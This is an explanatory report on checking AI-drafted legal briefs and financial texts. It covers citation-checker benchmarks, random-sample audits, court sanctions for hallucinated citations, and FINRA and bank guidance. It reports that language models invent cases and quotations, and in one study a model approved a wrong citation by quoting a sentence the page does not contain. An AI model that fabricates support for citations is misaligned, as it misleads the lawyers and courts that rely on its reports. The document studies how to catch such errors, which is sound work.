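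Participants correctly judged 72.5 percent of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5 percent of those they checked with the labels. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance. Nearly all the statements they checked with U-Lens were wrong, so they misjudged about a quarter of the errors even when U-Lens directed them to the right place. Better triage helps reviewers find the right sentence, but they still have to compare it with the evidence correctly.

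The time saving of about 23 percent is similar to the savings in the other experiments. People were about 20 percent faster with SymGen, 24 percent faster with Highlighted Chain of Thought and 28 percent faster with the CSIRO passages, although PageGuide saved time only on right answers. The effect on errors is much less certain. PageGuide's gain comes from one experiment with 92 students, and the harm from highlights from one with 63. The PaperTrail experiment had 26 participants and the U-Lens experiment had 18. None of these experiments tested lawyers or compliance staff.

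Several U-Lens users worried about unmarked errors. One said they would never check a sentence without a mark, and others said jumping between marked spots left them with a patchy understanding of the text. They have reason to worry. When the software in the Sandia letter search failed to mark a target, people using it did worse than people without AI. A firm that uses triage could reserve one of every five checks for a claim chosen at random from the unmarked text. This would catch a few of the missed errors and, over time, show how many the ranking misses.

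## Automatic citation checkers as first readers

U-Lens estimates which statements are doubtful but doesn't open any sources. An automatic citation checker looks up each cited document and flags the citations that seem wrong, so people can read those first. Checkers find nearly all invented cases but miss many real cases cited for claims they don't support.

### Lookup, text search and judgement

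A checker asks three questions about each citation, starting with the cheapest.

| Question | Method | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist under that name? | Database lookup | Invented source, or a real citation number with the wrong case name |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Text search | Altered quotation |
| Does the cited page support the claim? | A model's judgement | Misgrounded citation |

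The lookup and the text search use exact matching, so they give the same answer every time. Only checking whether the source supports the claim needs a model. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a lookup is enough to find invented cases and mismatched names, while finding any other error requires the text of the opinion.

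A checker that only looks up whether a cited authority exists would miss a large share of the problem. Charlotin's database had grown to 2,203 cases by 19 October 2026, and *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

A lookup also raises false alarms, because no free database is complete. Liu and colleagues searched for 27,949 citations from appeals briefs in CourtListener, a free collection of US opinions, and failed to find 2,854, mostly citations in Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. A checker that treats every missing case as invented would flag about 20 citations in a brief with 200, even if all were real. Weaker models make this mistake. Given 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent as false, while OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and confirmed 40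 of the 132 through other sources. A good checker should report "not found" separately from "found under another name", which is much stronger evidence of an error.

CourtListener also does not record whether a later court has overruled a decision, so an outdated source can pass all three checks. An omission can also pass them.

### What an F1 score of 68.8 percent means

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test set of 1,300 short excerpts, to measure how well AI systems find bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are models' statements of what a case decided, which they checked by hand against Westlaw. In all, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations are wrong.

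The best systems were agents that could search CourtListener and the web, read opinions and decide what to look up next.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 in the researchers' agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |

Recall is another name for the detection rate, and precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which for Claude Code is 2 × 0.761 × 0.628 / 1.389, or 0.688. A system needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1, so one that flags everything gets a low F1.

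F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a law firm may not. For every 100 errors, Claude Code flags 63 and raises about 20 false alarms, while GPT-5 flags 84 and raises about 120. Switching to GPT-5 would therefore catch about 21 more errors but add about 100 false alarms, or roughly five per extra error caught. If a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss, many litigators would accept that trade-off, even though GPT-5 has the lower F1.

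GPT-5 found every invented case and every mismatched name, 95 percent of the altered quotations and 83 percent of the misrepresented rulings, but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers. In the paper's detailed results, wrong page numbers were harder to detect than misrepresentation for four of the five models in the researchers' agent, although misrepresentation is described as the hardest error in the paper's conclusion. Page numbers are hard to check mainly because free copies of opinions often lack the official ones, so a subscription to a commercial database would probably fix much of this. It would not fix the difficulty of detecting misrepresentation, which remains even with the full text.

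GPT-5 also reached the limit of 30 steps per excerpt in 29.5 percent of the excerpts, although half of them had two citations or fewer. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. A firm would do better to run a checker on one citation at a time than to give it a whole brief.

Newer models than these two now exist, so these scores are probably too low for current systems. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than errors that models make themselves.

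### The right case and the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested how well fourteen model configurations could judge whether a citation supports the sentence it is attached to. Verma, who works at Bloomberg, took real citations from court opinions and briefs, left some unchanged and corrupted others in one of three ways. The models received the text of the cited page, so missing page numbers could not explain any errors.

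| | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: a case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Caught: another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
| Caught: the right case but the wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Correct citations flagged by mistake | 4–44% | 5–52% |

A wrong page number is a good stand-in for a more serious error, because the wrong page comes from the same dispute and uses the same vocabulary but doesn't support the claim. The Chicago brief made a similar error when it cited *Barry v. Owens-Corning*, a decision about cutting jury awards in which the court refused to cut one.

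When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, it invented support for the citation about two-thirds of the time. In one example, a sentence quotes an opinion as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma had changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and quoted a sentence about context that does not appear on the page, so a lawyer who reads only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

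Most of the wrong-page examples include a quotation, and in 92 percent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. A plain text search would have caught these errors, which is a strong reason to have software compare quotations with the page before using a model.

Verma also tried telling the models to look for the quoted words and to judge the page instead of the topic. On court opinions, GPT-5 then caught 69 percent of the wrong pages, up from 56 percent, but it also flagged 17 percent of the correct citations, up from 12 percent. The other models also flagged more of both.

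Some apparent misses may not be errors, because a neighbouring page can happen to support the same claim. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84 to 88 percent of a small sample.

### Two models that must agree

Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* tests what models do when the correct answer is missing from the choices. Each of its 5,314 questions shows a passage from a court opinion that cites another case and asks which of several holdings, or legal conclusions, that case stands for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from a different case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

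Six ordinary language models picked a holding anyway in 38 to 86 percent of the questions that had no correct holding. Demir also tested four decision models, a recent kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of those questions, but it answered "none" for 26 percent of the questions that did have a correct holding.

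Combining the two kinds of model worked better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation in 18.4 percent of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same one, and sent the rest to a person, wrong citations fell to 9.4 percent, but needless reviews, where the right holding was available, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. The second model added about 1 percent to the price.

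The agreement rule removes 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions and adds 9.7 needless reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. In court filings the ratio is surely far higher. If a needless review takes 12 minutes and a wrong citation that reaches a judge takes ten hours to deal with, the ratio is 50. Demir calculated the best policy only for ratios up to ten. At ten, most pairs of models did best by sending more than half of the questions to a person, which left wrong citations in about 2 percent of questions or less. In high-stakes work, then, people still do most of the reading, even with a well-chosen pair of models.

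A checker's simple flag is more trustworthy than its graded verdict, judging by the results in *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that system, one copy of a model writes a legal answer and another copy audits each claim without seeing the first one's reasoning. Compared with two law-trained annotators on 148 claims, the audit caught 88 percent of the poorly supported ones, and 80 percent of its flags were right. But it agreed with the annotators only weakly when it had to label claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

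The researchers also let the audit decide when the model should rewrite its answer. The audit triggered rewrites of almost everything, and the answers got worse with each round. The share of answers that were correct with valid citations fell from 70.8 to 48.1 percent. Flags should go to a person, as the lawyer in the Lowe's case learned after asking Claude to correct its own quotations.

### Two hundred citations and a checker

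Suppose a long brief has 200 citations and 20 are wrong. That error rate is plausible for an unchecked draft. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1, a former default model for free ChatGPT users, write legal documents, 6.6 percent of its citations were invented or had the wrong case name. That figure leaves out real cases that don't support the claim they are cited for.

Suppose a checker reviews 200 citations, 20 of which are wrong, and that it detects 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct citations. It flags 16 of the 20 wrong citations and 18 of the 180 correct ones, 34 in all. Four of the 166 citations it does not flag are wrong.

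The people who read these citations also miss errors. The comparison of options below assumes that they catch 80 percent of the errors they look at, about the rate for source passages in the CSIRO experiment, and take two minutes per citation.

| What people read | Readings | Time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flagged citations | 34 | 68 min | 7.2 |
| The flagged citations, with a second person rereading those the first approved | 55 | 110 min | 4.6 |
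| The flagged citations and 50 random unflagged ones | 84 | 168 min | 6.2 |
| All 200 | 200 | 400 min | 4.0 |

Reading the flagged citations takes about five minutes per error found. Reading the other 166 finds only three more errors and takes more than 100 minutes for each. A second reading of the flagged citations is a much better use of time, because about three of the 21 that the first reader approved are errors, or one in seven, compared with one in 42 among the unflagged citations. The second reader has to work independently, though, and may well miss the same subtle errors as the first.

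The result depends heavily on the kind of error. If all 20 errors were citations to pages on the right topic that don't support the claim, the checker might flag only half. Reading only the flagged citations would then leave 12 errors.

### What a random sample can rule out

Reading the 50 random citations removes only one error on average, but it is the only part of the process that can show what the checker missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no amount of reading inside the selected pile can put an upper limit on the number of errors outside it, so someone has to read a random sample of the rest.

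Suppose a lawyer reads the 50 carefully enough to catch any error, and finds none. If nine of the 166 unflagged citations were wrong, the chance of picking 50 good ones would be 116/166 × 115/165 and so on for nine factors, or 3.6 percent. With eight wrong citations it would be 5.3 percent. The lawyer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most eight errors remain among the unflagged citations. That isn't very reassuring for a brief, and in this example, where four are wrong, the sample would contain no errors almost a quarter of the time.

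For 95 percent confidence, the sample size is roughly three times the size of the pile divided by the number of errors to rule out. This rule overstates the number somewhat when the sample is a large part of the pile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can avoid this proportion between the size of the pile and the number of errors allowed. To rule out even one error among 166 citations, the lawyer would have to read 158 of them.

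Sampling works much better across many documents. One hundred such briefs contain 16,600 unflagged citations. If a firm reads five from each brief, it would find about 12 errors in the sample of 500, and could then say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 3.9 percent of the unflagged citations are wrong. The sample adds ten minutes per brief. It shows how well the checker works in general, but can't establish that any particular brief is accurate. The firm has to choose the checker and its settings before reading the sample. If it changes them afterwards, it needs a new sample.

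Lawyers already use this method when they search millions of emails for documents that a lawsuit requires them to hand over. They call it an elusion test because it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search. Favro, the special master whom the court appointed to settle disputes over emails in a patent suit, describes one from 2023 in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. Deal Genius had set aside 590,706 documents as irrelevant, and a random sample of 2,397 of them contained two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08 percent.

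Applied to the whole pile, that rate comes to about 490 documents, and a sample with two hits cannot rule out 1,500. Deal Genius had just handed over only 54. Another search of the discarded pile then found 28 relevant documents, and Favro ordered the company to review 50 more that a different search had returned. A low rate in a large pile can still mean many missed errors, and when errors are rare to begin with, the checker can miss a large share of them. If 1 percent of a firm's citations are wrong and the sample shows that unflagged errors make up at most 0.5 percent of all citations, the checker may still have missed half of the errors.

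The size of that sample was probably deliberate. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces what it calls an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 to early elusion tests, since a sample of that size gives a margin of error of two percentage points. That is about 11,800 documents in a collection of 590,706. A firm should choose its sample size based on the number of errors it can tolerate.

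An elusion test also misses the errors people make on items they read. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, a professional body for e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical with five million documents. People read a million and mark 250,000 as relevant. A sample of the unread documents suggests that they include another 80,000 relevant ones, so the search seems to have found 76 percent of the relevant documents. But samples of the documents people read show that they wrongly rejected 300,000 and wrongly accepted 25,000, which lowers the figure to 37 percent. The author works for a company that sells e-discovery services and advises plaintiffs, but the arithmetic is correct. In the brief, seven errors remain after people read only the flagged citations, and a person saw and approved three of them, so a firm should also sample the citations people approved.

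Courts differ on how much sampling they require. ACEDS reports that a judge in a case over insulin prices rejected a plan to sample only the unread documents and ordered samples from all three groups. LinkedIn used generative AI to sort its documents in another case, and in 2026 the court refused to make it disclose elusion estimates. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the court found that LinkedIn had already disclosed what the case's protocol required. DLA Piper (2026) notes that people had reviewed samples from each category the AI produced.

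### Saved attention or false reassurance

Supporters of automatic checkers argue that people should focus on judgement instead of lookups. Checkers also catch errors that people miss. When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real mistakes by human lawyers in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" in place of "276 F.3d 659". They suggest that courts could screen filings this way, so that clerks spend less time searching for invented cases.

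Reviewers may stop reading whatever the checker leaves unflagged. Verma warns of "false reassurance", and a confident explanation beside an approved citation would increase that risk, as the AI explanations did in the CSIRO experiment. Nobody seems to have tested this with lawyers and citation checkers. The closest evidence is the Sandia result on unmarked targets.

The example with 200 citations shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose people read all 200 but, because they trust the checker, catch only 40 percent of the unflagged errors instead of 80. The checker has then done harm, because the brief goes out with 5.6 errors instead of 4.0. But if the flags also make people read the flagged citations more carefully and catch 90 percent of those errors, the total is back to 4.0. Since four errors in five are flagged, each percentage point of detection gained on the flagged citations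 makes up for four points lost on the others.

If a checker flags only half of the errors, each percentage point reviewers gain in catching flagged errors makes up for only one point lost in catching unflagged ones. Complacency is therefore most dangerous with the errors that checkers are worst at catching, such as a real case on the right topic that doesn't support the claim. A clean result is strong evidence that a case exists but much weaker evidence that it supports the argument, so the screen should show which checks a citation has passed instead of a single green tick.

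Firms can also make complacency less likely. According to ACEDS, one cause of misleading results is bias among reviewers who know that every document in their sample came from the rejected pile. A firm could mix the random unflagged citations with the flagged ones, add a few planted errors, and not tell reviewers which are which, so that they have less reason to skim.

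## What courts require of lawyers who use AI

Reading only the citations that a checker flags can save a lawyer hours, but American courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for everything in it, including text written by a program or a colleague. In the example with 200 citations, people read the 34 that the checker flagged and left 166 unread. Under a 2025 California ruling, leaving them unread would breach the signing lawyer's duty even if all 166 were correct.

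### What a signature promises

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a paper filed in a federal trial court, lawyer or not, promises to have made a reasonable inquiry first. The legal arguments must rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and the factual claims must have evidence behind them or be likely to have it after further investigation. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a lawyer who cites an invented case breaks it because, as the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* put it, a fake opinion is not "existing law".

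How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so a lawyer can make an honest mistake without breaking Rule 11. A judge who finds a breach can order the lawyer to pay the other side's fees or take a course, and can refer the lawyer for discipline. Appeals courts have their own rules against frivolous appeals and misconduct, and state courts have rules much like Rule 11.

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI, but it is guidance and does not bind courts. As LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) explains, lawyers must understand a tool reasonably well, or get help from someone who does, and must never rely on its output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review". How much checking is appropriate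 depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less when earlier tests of the tool give good reason to trust it.

The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts. If she tests the tool on a small subset and the summaries are accurate, she may not need to read all the contracts. A commentary in the National Law Review objects that good experience with a tool should never reduce verification, least of all in legal research.

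The test in the example is also weaker than it sounds. If the lawyer checks the summaries of 50 contracts chosen at random from 1,000 and finds no errors, she can be 95 percent confident only that no more than 56 of the other 950 summaries are wrong. That may be good enough for a first look at a company's contracts, but not for a list of those a buyer can cancel. Williams adds that a tool that does well on short documents may fail on long ones, so the test has to resemble the real work.

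### Two courts that told lawyers to read

In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal published its opinion as a warning because 21 of the 23 case quotations in the appellant's opening brief were fake. Most of the cases were real. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated motions for summary judgment, but *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment.

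Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the result through other AI programs to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. The judges accepted that he had not known that AI invents quotations, but ordered him to pay $10,000. They said that no court filing should contain a citation, from AI or anywhere else, that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

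In March 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit issued an opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) about two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, who had filed briefs in a dispute over a town's fireworks show. The judges counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, not including typos and sloppy citations.

Before deciding on a penalty, the court ordered the two lawyers to hand over a full copy of every authority they had cited, with the quoted words highlighted. It also asked whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They called the order void and did not answer, so the court never established that AI wrote the briefs, but it still punished them. It ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals and double its costs, plus $15,000 each. The appellate rule on frivolous appeals allows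 only fees and costs, so the $15,000 penalties relied on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something close to it. A careless lawyer who admitted the errors would probably not face the same penalty.

### A story about summaries and a draft from Westlaw

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the lawyer, Heather Hersh, did explain herself, but poorly. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit found 21 errors in her reply brief. Sixteen were invented quotations, and five were serious misstatements of law or fact. For example, the brief described *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanction that the court had affirmed.

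Hersh first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and that some "paraphrased summaries" had not matched the originals. The judges looked up the summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the false quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked directly, and then said it had just helped to organise her arguments, which they also did not believe. The court fined her $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid.

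In *United States v. Farris* (6th Cir., April 2026), Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a 40-year career, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's specialist legal AI platform, to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Every authority cited in Howe's briefs was real, but three of the quotations appear nowhere in the sources. The main brief also said that the court had reversed a harsher sentencing calculation in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Comparing the briefs with the sources would have caught these errors. The judges said that citing real cases did not excuse him.

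They listed six steps that "may" be relevant for lawyers who use AI:

- review and validate what the AI produces;
- consider telling clients about the AI or getting their informed consent;
- protect confidential information and legal privilege;
- adopt a firm-wide policy on AI;
- bill ethically for work done with AI;
- keep up with local guidelines.

Only the first step concerns accuracy, and the list doesn't detail how to carry it out. The judges were firmer in the next paragraph, telling lawyers to examine the accuracy of every citation they present. They faulted Howe for leaving supervision to staff instead of "himself or another attorney". A firm that divides up the checking could read this as allowing a second lawyer to do it, but the California judges put the duty on the lawyer responsible for the filing.

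The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the chief judge for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. A sanction in one court can also count against a lawyer in another. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let a Florida lawyer, T. Michael Morgan, appear in a case. A federal judge in Wyoming had sanctioned Morgan the year before over eight cases that his firm's AI platform had made up.

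### Does reading a passage count as reading the case?

The wording of *Noland* suggests that lawyers must read whole decisions. The judges described a duty to read "the legal authorities they cite", and an authority is a whole decision. This makes sense because an accurate passage can still mislead, like the description of the camping law in *Byrd v. State*. A lawyer who reads only the excerpt also lets a search program decide which part of the decision matters. The California judges, quoting a Florida ruling, said that lawyers cannot delegate the checking of citations to any form of technology.

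But the same judges said lawyers must read authorities to determine that they "stand for the propositions for which they are cited". If the passage contains the court's own conclusion, and the lawyer has confirmed the outcome and that the decision is still good law, reading the rest may add nothing. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and what is reasonable for the main precedent in a case may be excessive for an undisputed point. For example, briefs routinely cite a decision just to show how closely an appeals court reviews a trial judge's ruling, and few judges would expect the lawyer to read thirty pages about an unrelated contract dispute to confirm that.

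None of these four opinions settles the question. Mostafavi had not read the cases, Irion and Egli never described their checking, and Howe admitted that his was inadequate. Hersh came closest to raising the question by claiming that she had trusted summaries, but the judges didn't believe her and so didn't need to decide how to treat honest reliance on a summary. The remarks about reading in *Noland* and *Whiting* went further than those cases required, and a later court could narrow them.

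The strict view is the safer one for a filing. Judges rarely ask how a lawyer checked a citation unless it turns out to be wrong, and then she has to defend relying on the excerpt that misled her. If she had cited *Byrd* for the camping law, she would have to explain why she stopped reading before the court struck the law down. A passage is therefore enough to reject a citation, but she should open the decision before approving one, at least for every case that part of the argument depends on.

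California may be loosening the wording of lawyers' duty to verify. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574, a law on lawyers' use of AI, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version, in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, copied the phrase "personally read and verified" from *Noland*. TypeLaw's *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* (2026) describes the final duty only as having personally verified the source. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* mentions "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material. If "read" was dropped, lawyers who check passages have a better argument under the statute, but *Noland* remains a published precedent.

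In June 2025 the English High Court decided *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* together. In the second case a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior judge, said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and so must lawyers who rely on other people's AI research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. A passage copied from an official collection of judgments might meet the English standard more easily than the Californian one, but the court did not discuss excerpts.

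### Five ways to deal with costly checking

Williams sees five options for a lawyer who can't check AI output cheaply: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts she can check, check everything whatever the cost, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. For the earlier example of a memo with 40 claims, these options would work out roughly as follows.

| Option | What she does | Time |
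|---|---|---|
| Decline the task | Sends the client elsewhere | None |
| Do without the tool | Writes the whole memo herself | 240 min |
| Use the tool for part of the work | Has AI draft the half based on the client's own documents, and writes the legal half | 190 min |
| Check everything | Reads the full opinion for all 40 claims | 540 min |
| Check part and accept the risk | Reads a passage beside each claim | 140 min |

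She spends 120 of the 190 minutes on the half she writes and 70 on the half that AI drafts, including two minutes to check each of its 20 claims. This option saves less time than reading passages for everything, but the passages come from documents that she knows, and she finds the law herself.

Williams believes that the professional duties permit all five, although some could expose the lawyer to liability. By signing, the lawyer takes responsibility for any errors that remain after checking, but doesn't guarantee that there are none. Williams bases this on New York's model rule, which judges have been able to adopt since June 2026. The rule requires careful review and an independent check for "fabricated or fictitious" material. A real case that fails to support the claim does not clearly count as fabricated, so checking only part of a draft fits that rule better than it fits *Noland*.

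A strict duty to read also changes the comparison between working with and without AI. *Noland* covers citations from any source, so if the memo were a California brief citing 40 opinions, the lawyer would have to read them all even if she wrote the brief herself. The reading takes 480 minutes either way, and the total with the assistant is 540 minutes, so the assistant saves time if writing the brief by hand would take more than an hour on top of the reading. Yuvaraj's argument that checking cancels the benefit of AI is weaker under this rule, because the lawyer would have to do most of the checking anyway.

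### Certificates and the court that refused them

Some judges want a separate promise that someone has checked the AI's work. Davis (2026) issued such an order in *Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA*, a case in a federal trial court in eastern Texas, after a man representing himself admitted that AI had caused the errors in his part of a joint report. Any filing prepared with AI must now carry a certificate that names each tool and explains how the filer used it. The filer must also confirm that every part prepared with AI is accurate, including the facts. Without a certificate, the court assumes the filer did not use AI.

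The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers eastern Texas, considered a similar rule and rejected it. The proposal would have required filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the thirteen public comments argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. In its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court tells lawyers to check their filings carefully and warns that "I used AI" will be no excuse. The notice seems to cite the wrong appellate rule, 6(b)(1)(B), where Elrod's later account cites 46(b)(1)(B).

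A certificate makes the lawyer think about checking just before filing, and a false certificate is easier to prove than an inadequate inquiry. Under an order like the one in *Essandoh*, Hersh would have had to disclose her use of AI when she filed the brief, instead of after two rounds of questions. But a person who signs a brief without reading its cases, as Larry Mason did in Chicago, can also sign a certificate without checking. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinations.

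An AI certificate also does not catch errors copied from other briefs. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in March 2026, an immigration lawyer's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and contained a false quotation. She told the court that she had never used AI and had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could not find. The judges found her denial plausible and only publicly admonished her. On her account, she could have honestly left out the certificate and still filed the same false citations. The duty in *Noland* would have covered her because it applies to citations from any source.

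Neither a certificate nor the Fifth Circuit's notice specifies how to check, but judges ask lawyers how they checked once something has gone wrong. Irion and Egli argued that legal privilege protected them from answering. Bush rejected this because explaining whether and how someone checked the citations reveals no legal advice. Notes and earlier drafts are still protected. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog (2026) suggests that the ruling may encourage trial judges to order similar disclosures. A lawyer who had kept a review record could answer such an order quickly.

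### What the other side is expected to notice

In *Dec v. Mullin* the government's lawyers had also missed the false citations. The judges wrote that this "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", and pointed out that lawyers can now submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis for checking. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the court did not impose a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. It contrasts the case with *In re Prince Global Holdings*, a New York bankruptcy in which opposing lawyers found invented citations in an emergency motion and alerted the party that had filed it. That party then reported the errors to the court and credited the opposing lawyers with finding them.

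Lawyers also have a financial reason to check the other side's citations. In *Noland* the court refused to award the defendants any fees over the false citations. They had not reported the errors and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised the issue, though they had also failed to document their spending. In *Whiting*, the city suggested in a footnote to its brief that the other side's citations were not legitimate. This prompted the court's inquiry, and the court awarded the city its legal fees for the appeals.

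## How American financial regulators judge human review

Financial regulators examine firms routinely, so unlike judges, they can ask about human review before anyone has found an error. Binding rules require brokers to have a qualified person approve some texts before use. Federal regulators have given banks guidance but no binding rules on reviewing language model output, though the laws on what a bank may tell its customers still apply.

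### Approval before a brochure goes out

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can fine or expel firms that break its rules.

Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business and reasonably designed to keep its staff within securities law and FINRA's rules. Like Rule 11, this standard leaves room for honest mistakes, so one wrong letter doesn't prove that the system was unreasonable. But a firm that let a model write to clients without anyone supervising the results would have trouble defending its system.

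Rule 2210 covers communications with the public. It defines a "retail communication" as a written text that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. With some exceptions, a registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified for the role with FINRA, must approve each one before the firm uses it. A retail communication has to be fair and balanced, and it can't be false or misleading.

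Both rules apply whether a person or a model drafted the text. *GenAI*, the generative AI section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes the rules as technologically neutral. If an adviser has a model write a brochure for 400 clients, a principal must approve it, just as if the adviser had written it. An email to one client doesn't need advance approval, but the firm must still supervise it.

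If a firm uses a model to write 400 different letters, one for each client, each letter would arguably be individual correspondence, so the firm could produce far more text with fewer approvals. Relying on this would be unwise if the letters share most of their wording, because FINRA could treat them as one communication.

Rule 2210 doesn't prescribe how the principal should check a brochure. Suppose a brochure claims that a fund returned 7.2 percent a year over five years, but the figure in the fund's own report is 6.2 percent. A principal who reads for tone and missing disclaimers, much as Larry Mason read the Chicago brief for typos, could easily approve it. If the firm then published the brochure, it would have met the rule's approval requirement but broken its ban on false statements.

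### What a log can show

FINRA's oversight report is guidance, with suggestions that firms "may want to consider." FINRA reports that firms most often use generative AI to summarise long documents and extract information from them. That work suits side-by-side review because a passage in the document should support each claim.

To monitor these tools, FINRA suggests that firms store the prompts and the model's output, record which version of the model they used and when, and have people check the output regularly for errors and bias. If a client complains that a summary gave the wrong charge for leaving a fund early, the firm can check the stored prompt to see whether the model had the current fund documents, and use the version record to help find other summaries that may contain the same mistake.

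Neither record shows whether anyone compared the charge with its source, so the firm also needs a record of the review. If it keeps only the model's logs, it can reconstruct how the error arose but not how it got past review.

Some firms may use a model for part of their supervision, for example to choose which of the advisers' emails a principal reads. FINRA notes that their policies may then consider the model's reliability and accuracy. A firm could get some evidence of these by reading a random sample of the emails the model did not choose, just as it can sample unflagged citations.

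FINRA's list of risks also includes AI agents acting without human validation or approval. FINRA leaves firms to decide where a person should step in.

### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, which replaces SR 11-7, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

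The OCC (2026) announced that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, but not a language model that writes the letter explaining the bank's decision.

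Banks still have to control the tools that the guidance leaves out. Cutover, a software company, quotes a footnote under which a bank's own risk management practices should guide those controls. Each bank therefore had to decide for itself how to review a model's draft.

The exclusion is easy to miss in a compliance memo. Suppose a model writes that "under SR 26-2, the bank must validate its drafting assistant" and cites a genuine paragraph about validation. The document is current and the paragraph is on topic, but the claim is wrong on two counts, because the guidance doesn't cover drafting assistants and doesn't require anything. A reviewer needs to read the footnote on scope as well as the paragraph to see that the claim is wrong.

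Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination. Examiners were mostly gathering facts and had not ordered banks to adopt particular practices.

### What OCC examiners look for

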